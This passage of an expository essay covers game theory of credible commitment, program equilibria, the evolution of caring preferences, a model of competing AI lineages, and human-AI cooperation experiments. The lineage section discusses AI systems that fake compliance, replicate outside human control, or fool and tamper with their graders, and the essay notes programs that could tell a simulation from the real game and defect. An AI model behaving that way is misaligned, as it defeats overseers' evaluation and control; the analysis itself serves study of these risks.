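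The manufacturer then trains a second supplier, which raises the manufacturer's outside option to 2.5. Losing the first supplier would now cost it only 1.17, so it has a reason to cheat, even though its dealings with that supplier haven't changed. A deposit of 0.84 would be enough to restore cooperation. The first supplier should ask for the deposit before the training is finished, while the manufacturer still has a reason to agree.

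## What makes a promise to cooperate credible

A deposit can make cheating unprofitable, but most promises come without one. Suppose that before a single round of the running example, A tells B it will cooperate. B does better by defecting whether or not it believes A. B also has little reason to believe A. B's cooperation raises A's payoff whatever A does, so A would say the same thing if it meant to cheat. Economists call messages like this *cheap talk*, because sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff or bind anyone.

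Language models often break announcements of this kind. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players and assigned each model a public announcement. The models broke these announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases, but they hadn't chosen them, so this is weaker evidence about promises models make themselves. Writing a promise down isn't enough either, since language-model agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) broke contracts when it was convenient.

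### What a commitment must do

A promise becomes credible when the party making it changes what it can do later, or what it would gain by cheating. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about it in 1956 and 1960. In one of the paper's examples, a player hands the decision to an agent, with an instruction that the player can't withdraw.

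A's instruction to its agent has to depend on what B does. If the agent must cooperate whatever happens, B defects and gets 5. If the agent must copy B's choice, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates without having promised anything.

A must also be unable to overrule the agent. Once B has cooperated, A would get 5 instead of 3 by overruling it, and B can foresee this. Finally, B must know about the instruction before choosing. If B can't see it, A can gain by dropping it without affecting B's choice. Economists disagree about whether hidden instructions can ever matter. Kalai and colleagues cite one paper arguing that they can't really change a game's equilibrium and another arguing that, under a stricter definition of equilibrium, they can change the payoffs drastically.

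### Emotions as commitments

Feelings can also bind people to their promises, as Jack Hirshleifer argued in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) asked whether a self-interested person would choose to have a conscience. His example is blushing. A blush can embarrass a liar, but being known as someone who blushes can be an advantage where people need to trust each other.

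Suppose B moves first in the running example and A replies. A selfish A would defect whatever B did, so B defects and both get 1. Now suppose A would feel guilty about cheating a cooperator, and that this guilt would lower A's payoff by more than 2. A would then return B's cooperation. If B can see this, B cooperates and both get 3. If B can't see it, B defects and both still get 1.

Visible attachment makes a promise to cooperate credible in some games but invites exploitation in others. In the running example, an A with a care weight α above 1/4 cooperates even with a defector, so a selfish B who moves first and can see A's attachment defects and takes 5. To prevent this, A needs a feeling that depends on how B behaves. In the second example, an A with α = 0.5 cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. B then gets 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting, so B cooperates.

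If a feeling earns trust, people without it gain by imitating its signs. Frank's model, which he developed further in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, contains honest people, who cooperate, and mimics, who look honest but defect. Telling them apart takes effort. Suppose that, with the running example's payoffs, scrutinizing others lowers a person's payoff by 0.5 and always identifies a mimic. An honest person who scrutinizes others finds an honest partner and ends up with 2.5, leaving the mimics to deal with each other and get 1. An honest person who trusts everyone averages 3h, where h is the share of people who are honest. Scrutiny therefore raises an honest person's average payoff only if h is below 5/6.

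Suppose also that the more successful type becomes more common. Below 5/6, honest people check their partners, do better than mimics and increase. Above 5/6, they stop checking. Mimics then average 1 + 4h, which is more than 3h, and they increase instead. The population settles at about 83 per cent honest. In general the share is

h = 1 − cost of scrutiny/(R − S)

Halving the payoff lost to scrutiny raises the share of honest people to 92 per cent, and doubling it lowers the share to 67 per cent. If scrutiny reduces payoffs by more than 2, honest people who use it end up with less than 1, and mimics take over. As long as scrutiny reduces payoffs at all, some mimics remain, because people stop checking when nearly everyone is honest.

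In practice, people also make mistakes when they scrutinise strangers. Suppose half of all strangers are honest and half are mimics, and that 90 per cent of honest people and 30 per cent of mimics have a warm smile. A stranger with a warm smile is then honest with probability 0.75. If mimics learn to smile as convincingly as honest people, the probability falls to 0.5 and B learns nothing from the smile. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) reports that psychologists have begun to test this theory of emotions in experiments.

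### Programs that read each other

A computer program can express a conditional promise more precisely than a feeling can. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. In the running example, two players who submit it get 3 each. If one of them submits any other program instead, that player faces defection and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once and don't care about each other.

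Tiny differences between the programs break this arrangement. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program, which doesn't change its behavior, makes the other defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its rules of proof never prove anything false.

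Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each one's choice depends on the other's. The proof uses a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. If it were provable that both FairBots cooperate, each would find a proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Both FairBots find such a proof and cooperate. Critch showed that this still works when the programs only consider proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough.

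The outcome depends on which proof the programs look for. If each program instead looks for a proof that the other will defect, and defects if it finds one, then both defect by the same theorem. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld explains this in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that needs no proofs and cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would respond to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of them cooperates without looking. Every program up the chain then copies that cooperation.

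Suppose B submits this program and A submits one that always defects. A gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

Cooperating yields 3, so always defecting is no better when ε ≤ 1/2. The limit is the same in the second example, where always defecting yields 2 + 2ε.

Defecting some of the time is more tempting in the running example. If ε is 1/2 and A's program defects at random half of the time, B's program cooperates three quarters of the time and A averages 3.125. To deter every program of this kind, ε must be at most 1/3. Tit-for-tat has a matching limit in the repeated game, where the discount factor δ plays the role of 1 − ε. Cheating a tit-for-tat player once gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so δ must be at least 2/3 to deter it.

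A smaller ε deters cheating better but takes more computation, because the chain of simulations is about 1/ε long on average. With more than two players, each simulation can start several others, so the number may grow without limit. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer discuss this problem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024).

Players can cooperate even when their programs use different methods. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that his program and FairBot cooperate with each other. The program that checks for an exact copy of itself cooperates with neither.

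### The commitment folk theorem

A lawyer, like a program, can be a commitment device. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each person can go without a lawyer, hire a tough one who always defects, or hire a flexible one who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3 with the running example's payoffs. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other person does. This works only if the lawyers can recognise each other's type and the clients cannot overrule them.

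Conditional promises can also contradict each other or leave the outcome unsettled. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, they can't both keep their word. If two players each promise to copy the other, they can keep their promises by both defecting or by both cooperating. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by letting each player's commitment device respond to the other player's device instead of that player's final choice. For example, a flexible lawyer responds to the type of lawyer on the other side.

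They prove that, for any two-player game with finitely many choices, some set of voluntary devices can sustain every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least their minimax level, the lowest payoff the other can force on them. The folk theorem for repeated games covers much the same payoffs but requires patient players, whereas their theorem applies to a game played only once.

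Like the older theorem, it also allows lopsided terms and mutual defection, so two people who can sign a binding contract still have to choose the same one. Kalai and colleagues think people are fairly likely to do so if they can first engage in cheap talk. The researchers leave open which of their mathematical devices could exist in practice.

### Language models that write and read programs

Until recently, people had to write the programs for these games, and reading an opponent's code was hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing code was so unreliable that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. Oesterheld remembers another early tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

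Language models can read code much more flexibly. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right about 88 per cent of the time, and about 84 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Models did worse on strategies that used chance.

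The researchers then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played ten rounds with the running example's payoffs. Each agent wrote ten versions of its program, and before writing each version after the first, it could see the opponent's previous version. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The other two types exploited the non-deceptive agents, but only moderately.

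In a simulated population where more successful types spread, non-deceptive agents could persist once they were common, but so could deceptive agents. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, agents instructed only to maximise their payoff displaced both types.

This is only weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation. The programs examined each other's code most in the first version and much less in later versions, when they came to rely on simple strategies like tit-for-tat. Since each program played ten rounds, ordinary reciprocity could explain much of the cooperation. A cleaner test would have the programs play a single round, where they could respond only to each other's code.

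In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them. Two strategies with similar conditions for cooperating can then be recognised as similar even if they share no wording. But the players depend on the model's interpretation, and a misleading description may produce a wrong one.

### When inspection is partial

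Real parties usually can't read each other like this. Firms keep their trading programs secret, and nobody can read a person's mind. Institutions are a partial exception, since outsiders can study their laws and constitutions. Parties can also agree to give up some secrecy. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies devices that reveal private information only if the other side does its part.

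Partial information about an opponent's program can still support cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models programs that receive only a belief about the opponent's program, for example from questioning it without seeing its code. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma simulations, more transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread.

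A simple case shows how good an inspection has to be. Suppose B commits to cooperate unless an inspection flags A as a cheat. The inspection catches a cheating A with probability d and wrongly flags an honest A with probability f. A cooperates if

d ≥ [(T − R) + f(R − S)]/(T − P)

| False alarms (f) | Detection needed (d), running example | Detection needed (d), second example |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
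| 10% | 58% | 65% |
| 20% | 65% | 80% |
| 30% | 73% | 95% |

An inspection that misses many cheats can therefore be good enough, as long as it rarely flags honest parties. False alarms do more damage in the second example because A would gain less from cheating but would also lose less from being caught.

Publishing code achieves little if the other side can't check that the published program is the one that will run, or if its owner can replace it later, which a party may become able to do as its power grows. Neural networks are also hard to read, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large one. Other people can run a published model on many test cases, but this is reliable only if the model behaves the same way outside the tests. Oesterheld's program has the same weakness, because an opponent that could tell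 a simulation from the real game could cooperate in the simulation, defect in the game and collect 5.

Even a perfect prediction of a program's behaviour isn't evidence that the program cares. FairBot gives no weight to anyone else's payoff, yet it cooperates reliably with a copy of itself. A system that cares about people and one that finds it useful to appear caring may give the same answers in every test, and none of a network's weights is labelled as care. A test would be evidence of care only if it showed the system giving something up when it had nothing to gain from being seen to do so.

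### What can each side verify before it relies on the other?

Suppose two delivery firms use software agents to share spare lorries, with the same payoffs as in the running example. Firm B's agent cooperates unless an auditor flags firm A's code. The auditor catches 60 per cent of cheating programs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones. A does better by cooperating, because at that rate of false alarms the auditor only needs to catch 58 per cent of cheating programs to make cheating the worse choice.

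A also needs to verify that B's agent follows this rule and that B can't change the agent after the audit. An outside company could run both programs and confirm this.

If A then learns how the auditor works and can write a cheating program that the auditor catches only half the time, A again does better by cheating. B can make such a program harder to write by keeping some of the tests secret, but then A can't check for itself how often the audit flags honest programs.

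## Whether caring types survive competition

A caring party gives up some of its own payoff whenever it helps someone who gives nothing back. A shopkeeper who lets poor customers pay late may earn less than a stricter rival, and if new shopkeepers copy whoever earns most, leniency may die out. The calculations so far treat each party's care weight as fixed. If care weights can spread or disappear, a caring party's successors may not care.

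### Preferences guide play, and payoffs decide what spreads

In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study whether caring types survive competition, now called the *indirect evolutionary approach*. People inherit or copy a preference, such as a care weight, then meet in pairs and act on it. A preference becomes more common if the people who hold it earn high material payoffs, whether or not they are satisfied. In the running example, someone with α = 0.7 who cooperates with a defector values the outcome at 0 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, but their material payoff, which is what counts for evolution, is 0.

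*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* explains that a preference affects its holder's payoff in two ways. It changes what the holder does, which for a caring person usually means giving something up. It can also change how others treat the holder, which may more than make up for the loss. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, showed that a taste for retaliation can spread, even though retaliating doesn't undo the damage.

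### When others can see the care

Suppose everyone can see everyone else's care weight, and a share x of people are carers with α = 0.7 while the rest are selfish. In the running example, the carers cooperate with everyone and average a payoff of 3x. The selfish people defect against everyone and average 1 + 4x, which is higher for every x. Being visible doesn't help the carers, because a selfish partner defects whatever the other person's care weight is.

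In the second example, people with α = 0.5 defect against selfish people and can cooperate with each other if they trust each other to do so. They then get 3 from each other and 2 from everyone else, while selfish people always get 2, so care spreads from any starting share. In the running example, a preference for cooperating only with people who share it would spread in the same way, because people with that preference would get 3 from each other and 1 from everyone else.

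Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2007 that if people nearly always see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, are stable. One intuition for this is the "secret handshake" argument, which Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, credit to the economist Arthur Robson. Suppose a population is stuck in mutual defection. Newcomers who defect against the residents but cooperate with each other do as well as the residents in most meetings and better in the rest.

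Visibility doesn't always favour care, however. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives the example of people fishing in one lake, where someone who puts in effort x while the other puts in y earns

(10 − y/2)x − x²

Two selfish people each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. A spiteful person, who cares about their own payoff minus half the other's, fishes harder. A selfish partner who sees this cuts back, and the spiteful person earns 16.02. Spiteful people can therefore enter a selfish population, but two of them together earn only 14.8 each, so they lose their advantage once they are common.

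If each person's effort instead made the other's more productive, with + y/2 in the formula, care would have the advantage. Two selfish people would earn 44.4 each. Someone with α = 0.25 would earn 44.6 with a selfish partner, because the partner would respond to the extra effort by working harder. Care would also last once it was common, because two such carers would earn 46.3 each, while a selfish person would earn 46.0 with a carer.

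All this assumes that people read each other correctly, and mimics like those in Frank's model have an incentive to prevent that. Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. In their model, cooperation in a game like the running example is stable only if the gain from cheating a cooperator is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This is the cost of the ability to deceive, divided by the chance of fooling an unsophisticated partner. The gain in the running example is 2. If the ability costs 0.6 and fools such a partner a quarter of the time, the effective cost is 2.4 and cooperation is stable, but at 40 per cent of the time the effective cost falls to 1.5 and cooperation is no longer stable.

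The outcome also changes if people can choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that neither selfish preferences nor efficient ones are then guaranteed to prevail.

### When nobody can see it

If preferences are hidden and people meet at random, caring changes only the carer's own behavior, and selfishness wins. Cooperation can still survive if people tend to meet others like themselves. The degree of assortment, σ, is the chance that someone with a rare preference meets another person who has it. If two siblings each copy one of their parents at random, they copy the same parent half the time, so σ is 1/2.

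In a population of defectors in the running example, everyone gets 1. A rare cooperator gets 3 when it meets another cooperator and 0 when it meets a defector, which averages 3σ, so cooperators can spread if σ is above 1/3. In a population of cooperators, everyone gets 3 and a rare defector averages 5 − 4σ, so defectors can't spread if σ is above 1/2.

Alger and Weibull (2013) proved in *Homo Moralis* that the stable preference is partly moral. It puts a moral weight κ on what would happen if both players acted alike, and κ equals σ, the probability that a rare newcomer meets its own kind. The newcomer meets residents with probability 1 − σ. Residents with κ = σ already choose what would maximise the average payoff from this mix of meetings, so a newcomer who behaves differently can't do better.

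In their working-paper version, Alger and Weibull (2012) let players randomise in the prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, their result means that nobody cooperates if σ is 1/4 or less and everyone does if it is 2/3 or more. Between these values, people cooperate with probability (4σ − 1)/(1 + σ), so siblings (σ = 1/2) would cooperate two thirds of the time. This range is wider than 1/3 to 1/2 because people who cooperate only occasionally can enter a population where full cooperators would fail. In the second example, defection can persist up to σ = 2/3 and cooperation can persist from σ = 1/2, so between 1/2 and 2/3 a population may keep whichever habit it started with.

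In the running example, players with a care weight equal to σ would cooperate at the same rate as moral players when both randomise. If cooperation survives in such a population, it is therefore weak evidence about whether the members are moral or caring.

### AI lineages that depend on human help

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether competition among AI systems would favour those that help people. Their competitors are *lineages*, each made up of running copies of AI models that share a policy, such as a model family. In each cycle of training and deployment, a share f of a lineage's copies help people and the rest work only on their own replication. Lo and Zhao call f the aligned share. The model has four main parts:

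- Helping costs a copy a fraction c of the new copies it could otherwise have financed.
- In each cycle there is a probability p of a shared failure, such as a fault in common infrastructure, that hits every copy at once.
- After a failure, people restore each helpful copy with probability s and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − s.
- Human restoration is worth h_H copies to each copy that receives it, and the lineage's own repairs are worth h_A to every copy.

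Growth compounds, so the lineage that wins in the long run has the highest average logarithm of growth:

p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

Here m is the number of new copies that a self-directed copy finances in a normal cycle. Averaging logarithms penalises near-extinction heavily. Suppose that c is 0.1, people never restore the wrong copies, and lineages can't repair themselves. A lineage with no helpful copies dies out at the first failure. If every copy helps, the lineage survives failures intact but grows 10 per cent less in every normal cycle. If a fifth of the copies help, it grows only 2 per cent less but loses the other four fifths at each failure. After 100 cycles, two of them with failures, the lineage with a fifth helping is about 170 times as large as the fully helpful one.

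The aligned share that grows fastest is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1. The first term is the *hedge*, the value of helping as insurance against shared failures. It rises when failures are more frequent and falls when helping costs more. *Leakage* comes from human restoration that reaches copies that didn't help. *Substitution* comes from the lineage's own repairs, which make human restoration less valuable. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1:

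| Targeting accuracy (s) | Own repair relative to human (h_A/h_H) | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share (f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Selection favours some helping only if people target accurately enough:

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

The same condition can be written as a limit on the lineage's ability to repair itself:

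h_A/h_H < (2s − 1)p/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

With these values of p and c, helping survives only if people target with more than 85.5 per cent accuracy, even when lineages can't repair themselves. With perfect targeting, helping disappears once a lineage's own repair capacity reaches about 20 per cent of people's. People could then still provide five sixths of a helpful copy's recovery, but its lineage would gain nothing by helping them. At 90 per cent accuracy, helping disappears once the lineage's capacity reaches only about 6 per cent of people's.

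Rewards in normal cycles work better than rescue. Suppose people also give the copies they favour a bonus worth a fraction B of a normal cycle's new copies. If (2s − 1)B is at least c, the bonus at least offsets the loss from helping, and the whole lineage helps, however rare failures are. With c = 0.1 and 90 per cent accuracy (s = 0.9), a bonus of 12.5 per cent is enough.

### Why needing people is not enough

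In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao's model shows a gap in this argument. Suppose one lineage's public-health work makes people richer, and they then restore twice as many copies of every lineage. Its rivals benefit just as much, but only the helpful lineage loses copies by doing the work. If all its copies help, and this reduces their number by 10 per cent each cycle, after 50 normal cycles the lineage will be about one two-hundredth the size of a self-directed rival that started equal. All the lineages need people, but competition favours helping only if people treat the helpers better than the others.

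People face a similar problem, because checking which systems helped takes effort, but everyone may benefit from the help this encourages. Lo and Zhao treat careful targeting as an inherited trait. If the benefits are shared equally, people who don't target reproduce faster and targeting dies out. If those who target keep some of the benefit, targeting can last, but only if enough people already do it. With p = 0.02, c = 0.1 and no self-repair, any helping is favoured only if at least 71 per cent of people target perfectly, assuming the rest restore copies at random. This part of the model seems the least realistic, since a government could pay inspectors out of taxes without waiting for a trait to spread.

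Competition can also reduce the lineages' need for people, because a lineage can invest in its own repairs instead of helping. At 90 per cent accuracy and c = 0.1, each unit of growth that a lineage gives up by helping brings it 8h_H in extra restoration. If giving up the same growth for its own repairs brings more, selection favours a complete switch to self-repair. A growing AI population can also end helping, without any new technology, if it has to share a fixed amount of human restoration. In the last row of the table, doubling the number of copies would raise h_A/h_H from 0.05 to 0.10, which is above the limit, and helping would disappear.

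### When some help is too little

A lineage that helps people with some of its copies may harm them with the rest. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the effects strengthen without limit, the aligned share must exceed

harm/(harm + benefit)

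where each is measured per unit of activity. Without rewards, the aligned share can't exceed p/c, which is 0.20 in the example, so a unit of helpful activity must do at least four times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm. At a share of 0.08 it must do about twelve times as much, and at 0.02 about fifty times. If the share is too low and AI can outgrow people without human restoration, the human population in the model falls to zero.

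AI that can't repair itself is less dangerous in the model. As the number of people falls, they restore fewer copies, so failures shrink the AI population and it does less harm. Lo and Zhao prove that such a population can't drive the number of people to zero if the harm it does per person has an upper limit.

Lo and Zhao also tested 400,000 combinations of parameters, assuming that lineages couldn't repair themselves. The aligned share was high enough in 2.4 per cent of them, and in 36 per cent when people also gave a bonus of 20 per cent in normal cycles. They chose the parameter ranges for illustration, so these figures are not probabilities. They had no record of past failures from which to estimate p.

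### Penalties and what follows them

People can also restrict the copying of systems that they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under such a penalty, leaving out failures and rewards. Self-directed systems ignore people's demands, and compliant ones help at a cost of 10 per cent. Others remain self-directed but either pay 15 per cent to look compliant or pay 20 per cent to replicate outside human control. Evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of the self-directed and compliant systems. The table gives each type's growth relative to a self-directed system without penalties:

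| Share of growth the penalty removes | Self-directed | Compliant | Looks compliant | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Real compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, systems do better by accepting the penalty than by helping. Above it, wrongful penalties hurt compliant systems so much that spending resources on looking compliant works better than complying. Cutting the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent would remove the upper limit, so better evaluation can make strong penalties safe. But if looking compliant takes fewer resources than complying, no penalty favours real compliance.

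Some AI systems have already evaded evaluation. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

Once restrictions end, the population moves towards whatever share the remaining incentives favour. If people then restore copies at random, and helping leaves a fully helpful lineage with 5 per cent fewer copies each cycle than a self-directed one, its size relative to the self-directed lineage falls to about 8 per cent of the starting value after 50 cycles. Lo and Zhao treat 50 cycles as roughly one human generation.

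The decline can be much slower if people still favour helpful copies. In three simulated cases, the aligned share averaged at least 0.87 over the first human generation, although the long-run shares were 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. The population typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those long-run shares. Good behaviour in the first decades after restrictions end would therefore be weak evidence of how much of the population would remain aligned in the long run.

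### If developers choose which variants persist

The results depend heavily on the assumption that copies in a lineage act independently, so some can help while others don't. Copies of one model may instead behave alike, and if they all make the same choice in each cycle, selection favours either full helping or none. With p = 0.02, c = 0.1 and perfect targeting, it then favours full helping only if the lineage's own repair capacity is below about 0.6 per cent of the human one, compared with 20 per cent for independent copies. The analysis also defines alignment by what systems do, so a lineage that helps in order to secure restoration counts as aligned whether or not it cares about anyone.

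Lo and Zhao say their model leaves out several things, including selection by the organisations that develop and deploy AI. At present, companies decide which models to train, copy and retire, so selection is closer to breeding than to natural selection. A company can keep a helpful variant that would lose an open competition, or retire a fast-growing one after a single bad test. In the model, such decisions would act like a large bonus or penalty, which could make helping worthwhile even without shared failures.

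The result then depends on what developers select for. A company that keeps the variants with the highest revenue or test scores favours helpful ones only as far as those measures track benefit to people. If the measures are unrelated to benefit, s is 1/2 and helping has no advantage. Competition between companies also discourages them from retiring profitable but harmful variants, because the company that does so bears the whole loss, while most of the benefit may go to people who aren't its customers.

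## How people and AI systems play these games

People who select AI systems for good behaviour, or decide whether to trust one, have to judge mostly by what the systems do. Experiments with simple games provide some evidence of that. They also show how people treat AI systems in return, which matters because neither side can sustain cooperation alone.

### One meeting with a machine

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments with almost 2,000 people from an online labour market. Each person played one game once, for a bonus of up to $2, with either another person or an AI agent. The agent was a simple program that cooperated as often as people in the same role had.

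In the prisoner's dilemma, T was 100 points, R was 70, P was 30 and S was 0. Greed and fear are both 30, so a player needs a care weight of at least 30/70, or about 0.43, to cooperate, whatever they expect their partner to do. Each group had about 100 players. Of those paired with a person, 49 per cent cooperated, compared with 36 per cent of those paired with the AI agent. This result is borderline, because if people treated the two alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 5.5 per cent of the time.

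Participants were about as likely to expect cooperation from the AI agent (52 per cent) as from a person (59 per cent), so distrust doesn't explain the gap. Among those who expected cooperation, 71 per cent cooperated with a person and 54 per cent with the agent. Among those who expected defection, about one in six cooperated with either. A fixed care weight would not produce this pattern, because expectations don't affect the threshold in this game. The pattern looks more like reciprocity, which people offered less readily to a machine. But participants may also have decided what to do first, then expected the other player to do the same.

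The gap was much larger in a trust game. The first player could end the game with 30 points each, or let the second player choose between 70 each and 100 for the second player alone. Second players, who knew their partner had already cooperated, returned the cooperation 75 per cent of the time when the partner was a person and 34 per cent of the time when it was an AI agent. In a Stag Hunt, where defecting on a cooperator lowers a player's own payoff, 86 per cent cooperated with a person and 80 per cent with the agent. Chance could easily explain that difference, so people weren't simply trying to score more than the machine.

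These choices don't show that people lack care, because the program gained nothing from its points. Someone who cares a great deal about others could take the extra money without feeling guilty. In two further experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI agent earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game. But people may not feel much sympathy for an institution either, so a better test would pay the agent's earnings to a particular person.

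The results also depend on where people live. In a study by Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 600 people in Japan played the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma, with bonuses of similar value. In the trust game, 66 per cent of second players returned a person's cooperation and 56 per cent returned an AI agent's. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41 per cent cooperated with a person and 42 per cent with an AI agent. The study was too small to rule out a modest gap in Japan between cooperation with people and with AI agents, but any such gap in the trust game is clearly smaller than the American one. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who exploited a cooperative AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

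### Repeated games, conversation and groups

People may treat a machine better if they expect to deal with it again. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 participants at two British universities each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, 180 of them with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. In each round, both players got 30 if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other got 0. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Participants earned £14.89 on average, including £5 for taking part.

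In theory, cooperation should be fairly easy here. The grim-trigger threshold is 0.35, and at δ = 0.8 a player needs to be only about 27 per cent sure that the partner will play grim trigger rather than always defect. Yet participants who couldn't talk to the model cooperated in only 49 per cent of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84 per cent, and a chat before every round to 85 per cent. Participants who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less often than those who chatted with GPT-5.2.

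In this repeated game, cheap talk can help players settle on one of the cooperative equilibria. GPT-5.2 also made cooperation easy by cooperating in the first round of at least about nine in ten games in every condition. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in at least 81 per cent of cases.

The researchers estimate that, among participants who chatted every round, 40 per cent of those paired with GPT-5.2 cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15 per cent of those paired with a human. Unconditional cooperation could be a sign of care, but it looks the same as grim or tit-for-tat until someone defects. Only about 16 per cent of the rounds with GPT-5.2 in this condition came after a defection, so the estimates are weak evidence of what participants would have done if the model had defected against them.

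*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment with groups of three people and one program. The final sample had 236 participants. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens, worth about 7 pence, and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. They described the program as a person to some groups and as an AI to others.

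For each token put into this pot, the giver loses 0.625 tokens and each of the other three players gains 0.375. Someone who cared equally about all three would need a care weight of at least 0.56 to contribute. Someone who gave no weight to an AI player's payoff would need a weight of at least 0.83 for the other two. If care drove contributions, the AI label should therefore have lowered them. The estimated difference was only 0.4 tokens, and the researchers' test ruled out a difference of more than 5.

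This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems. Participants saw only the group's total contribution, and they gave about as much when the program contributed nothing as when it contributed everything. If they barely reacted to a free rider, they were unlikely to react to a label. The test also treated members of the same group as independent, although they responded to each other, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

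The results of these studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The American participants could gain by exploiting a partner they would never meet again. Participants who played with GPT-5.2 would risk losing its cooperation if they cheated, so even a selfish person had good reason to cooperate. In the groups, nobody could tell what the AI had done.

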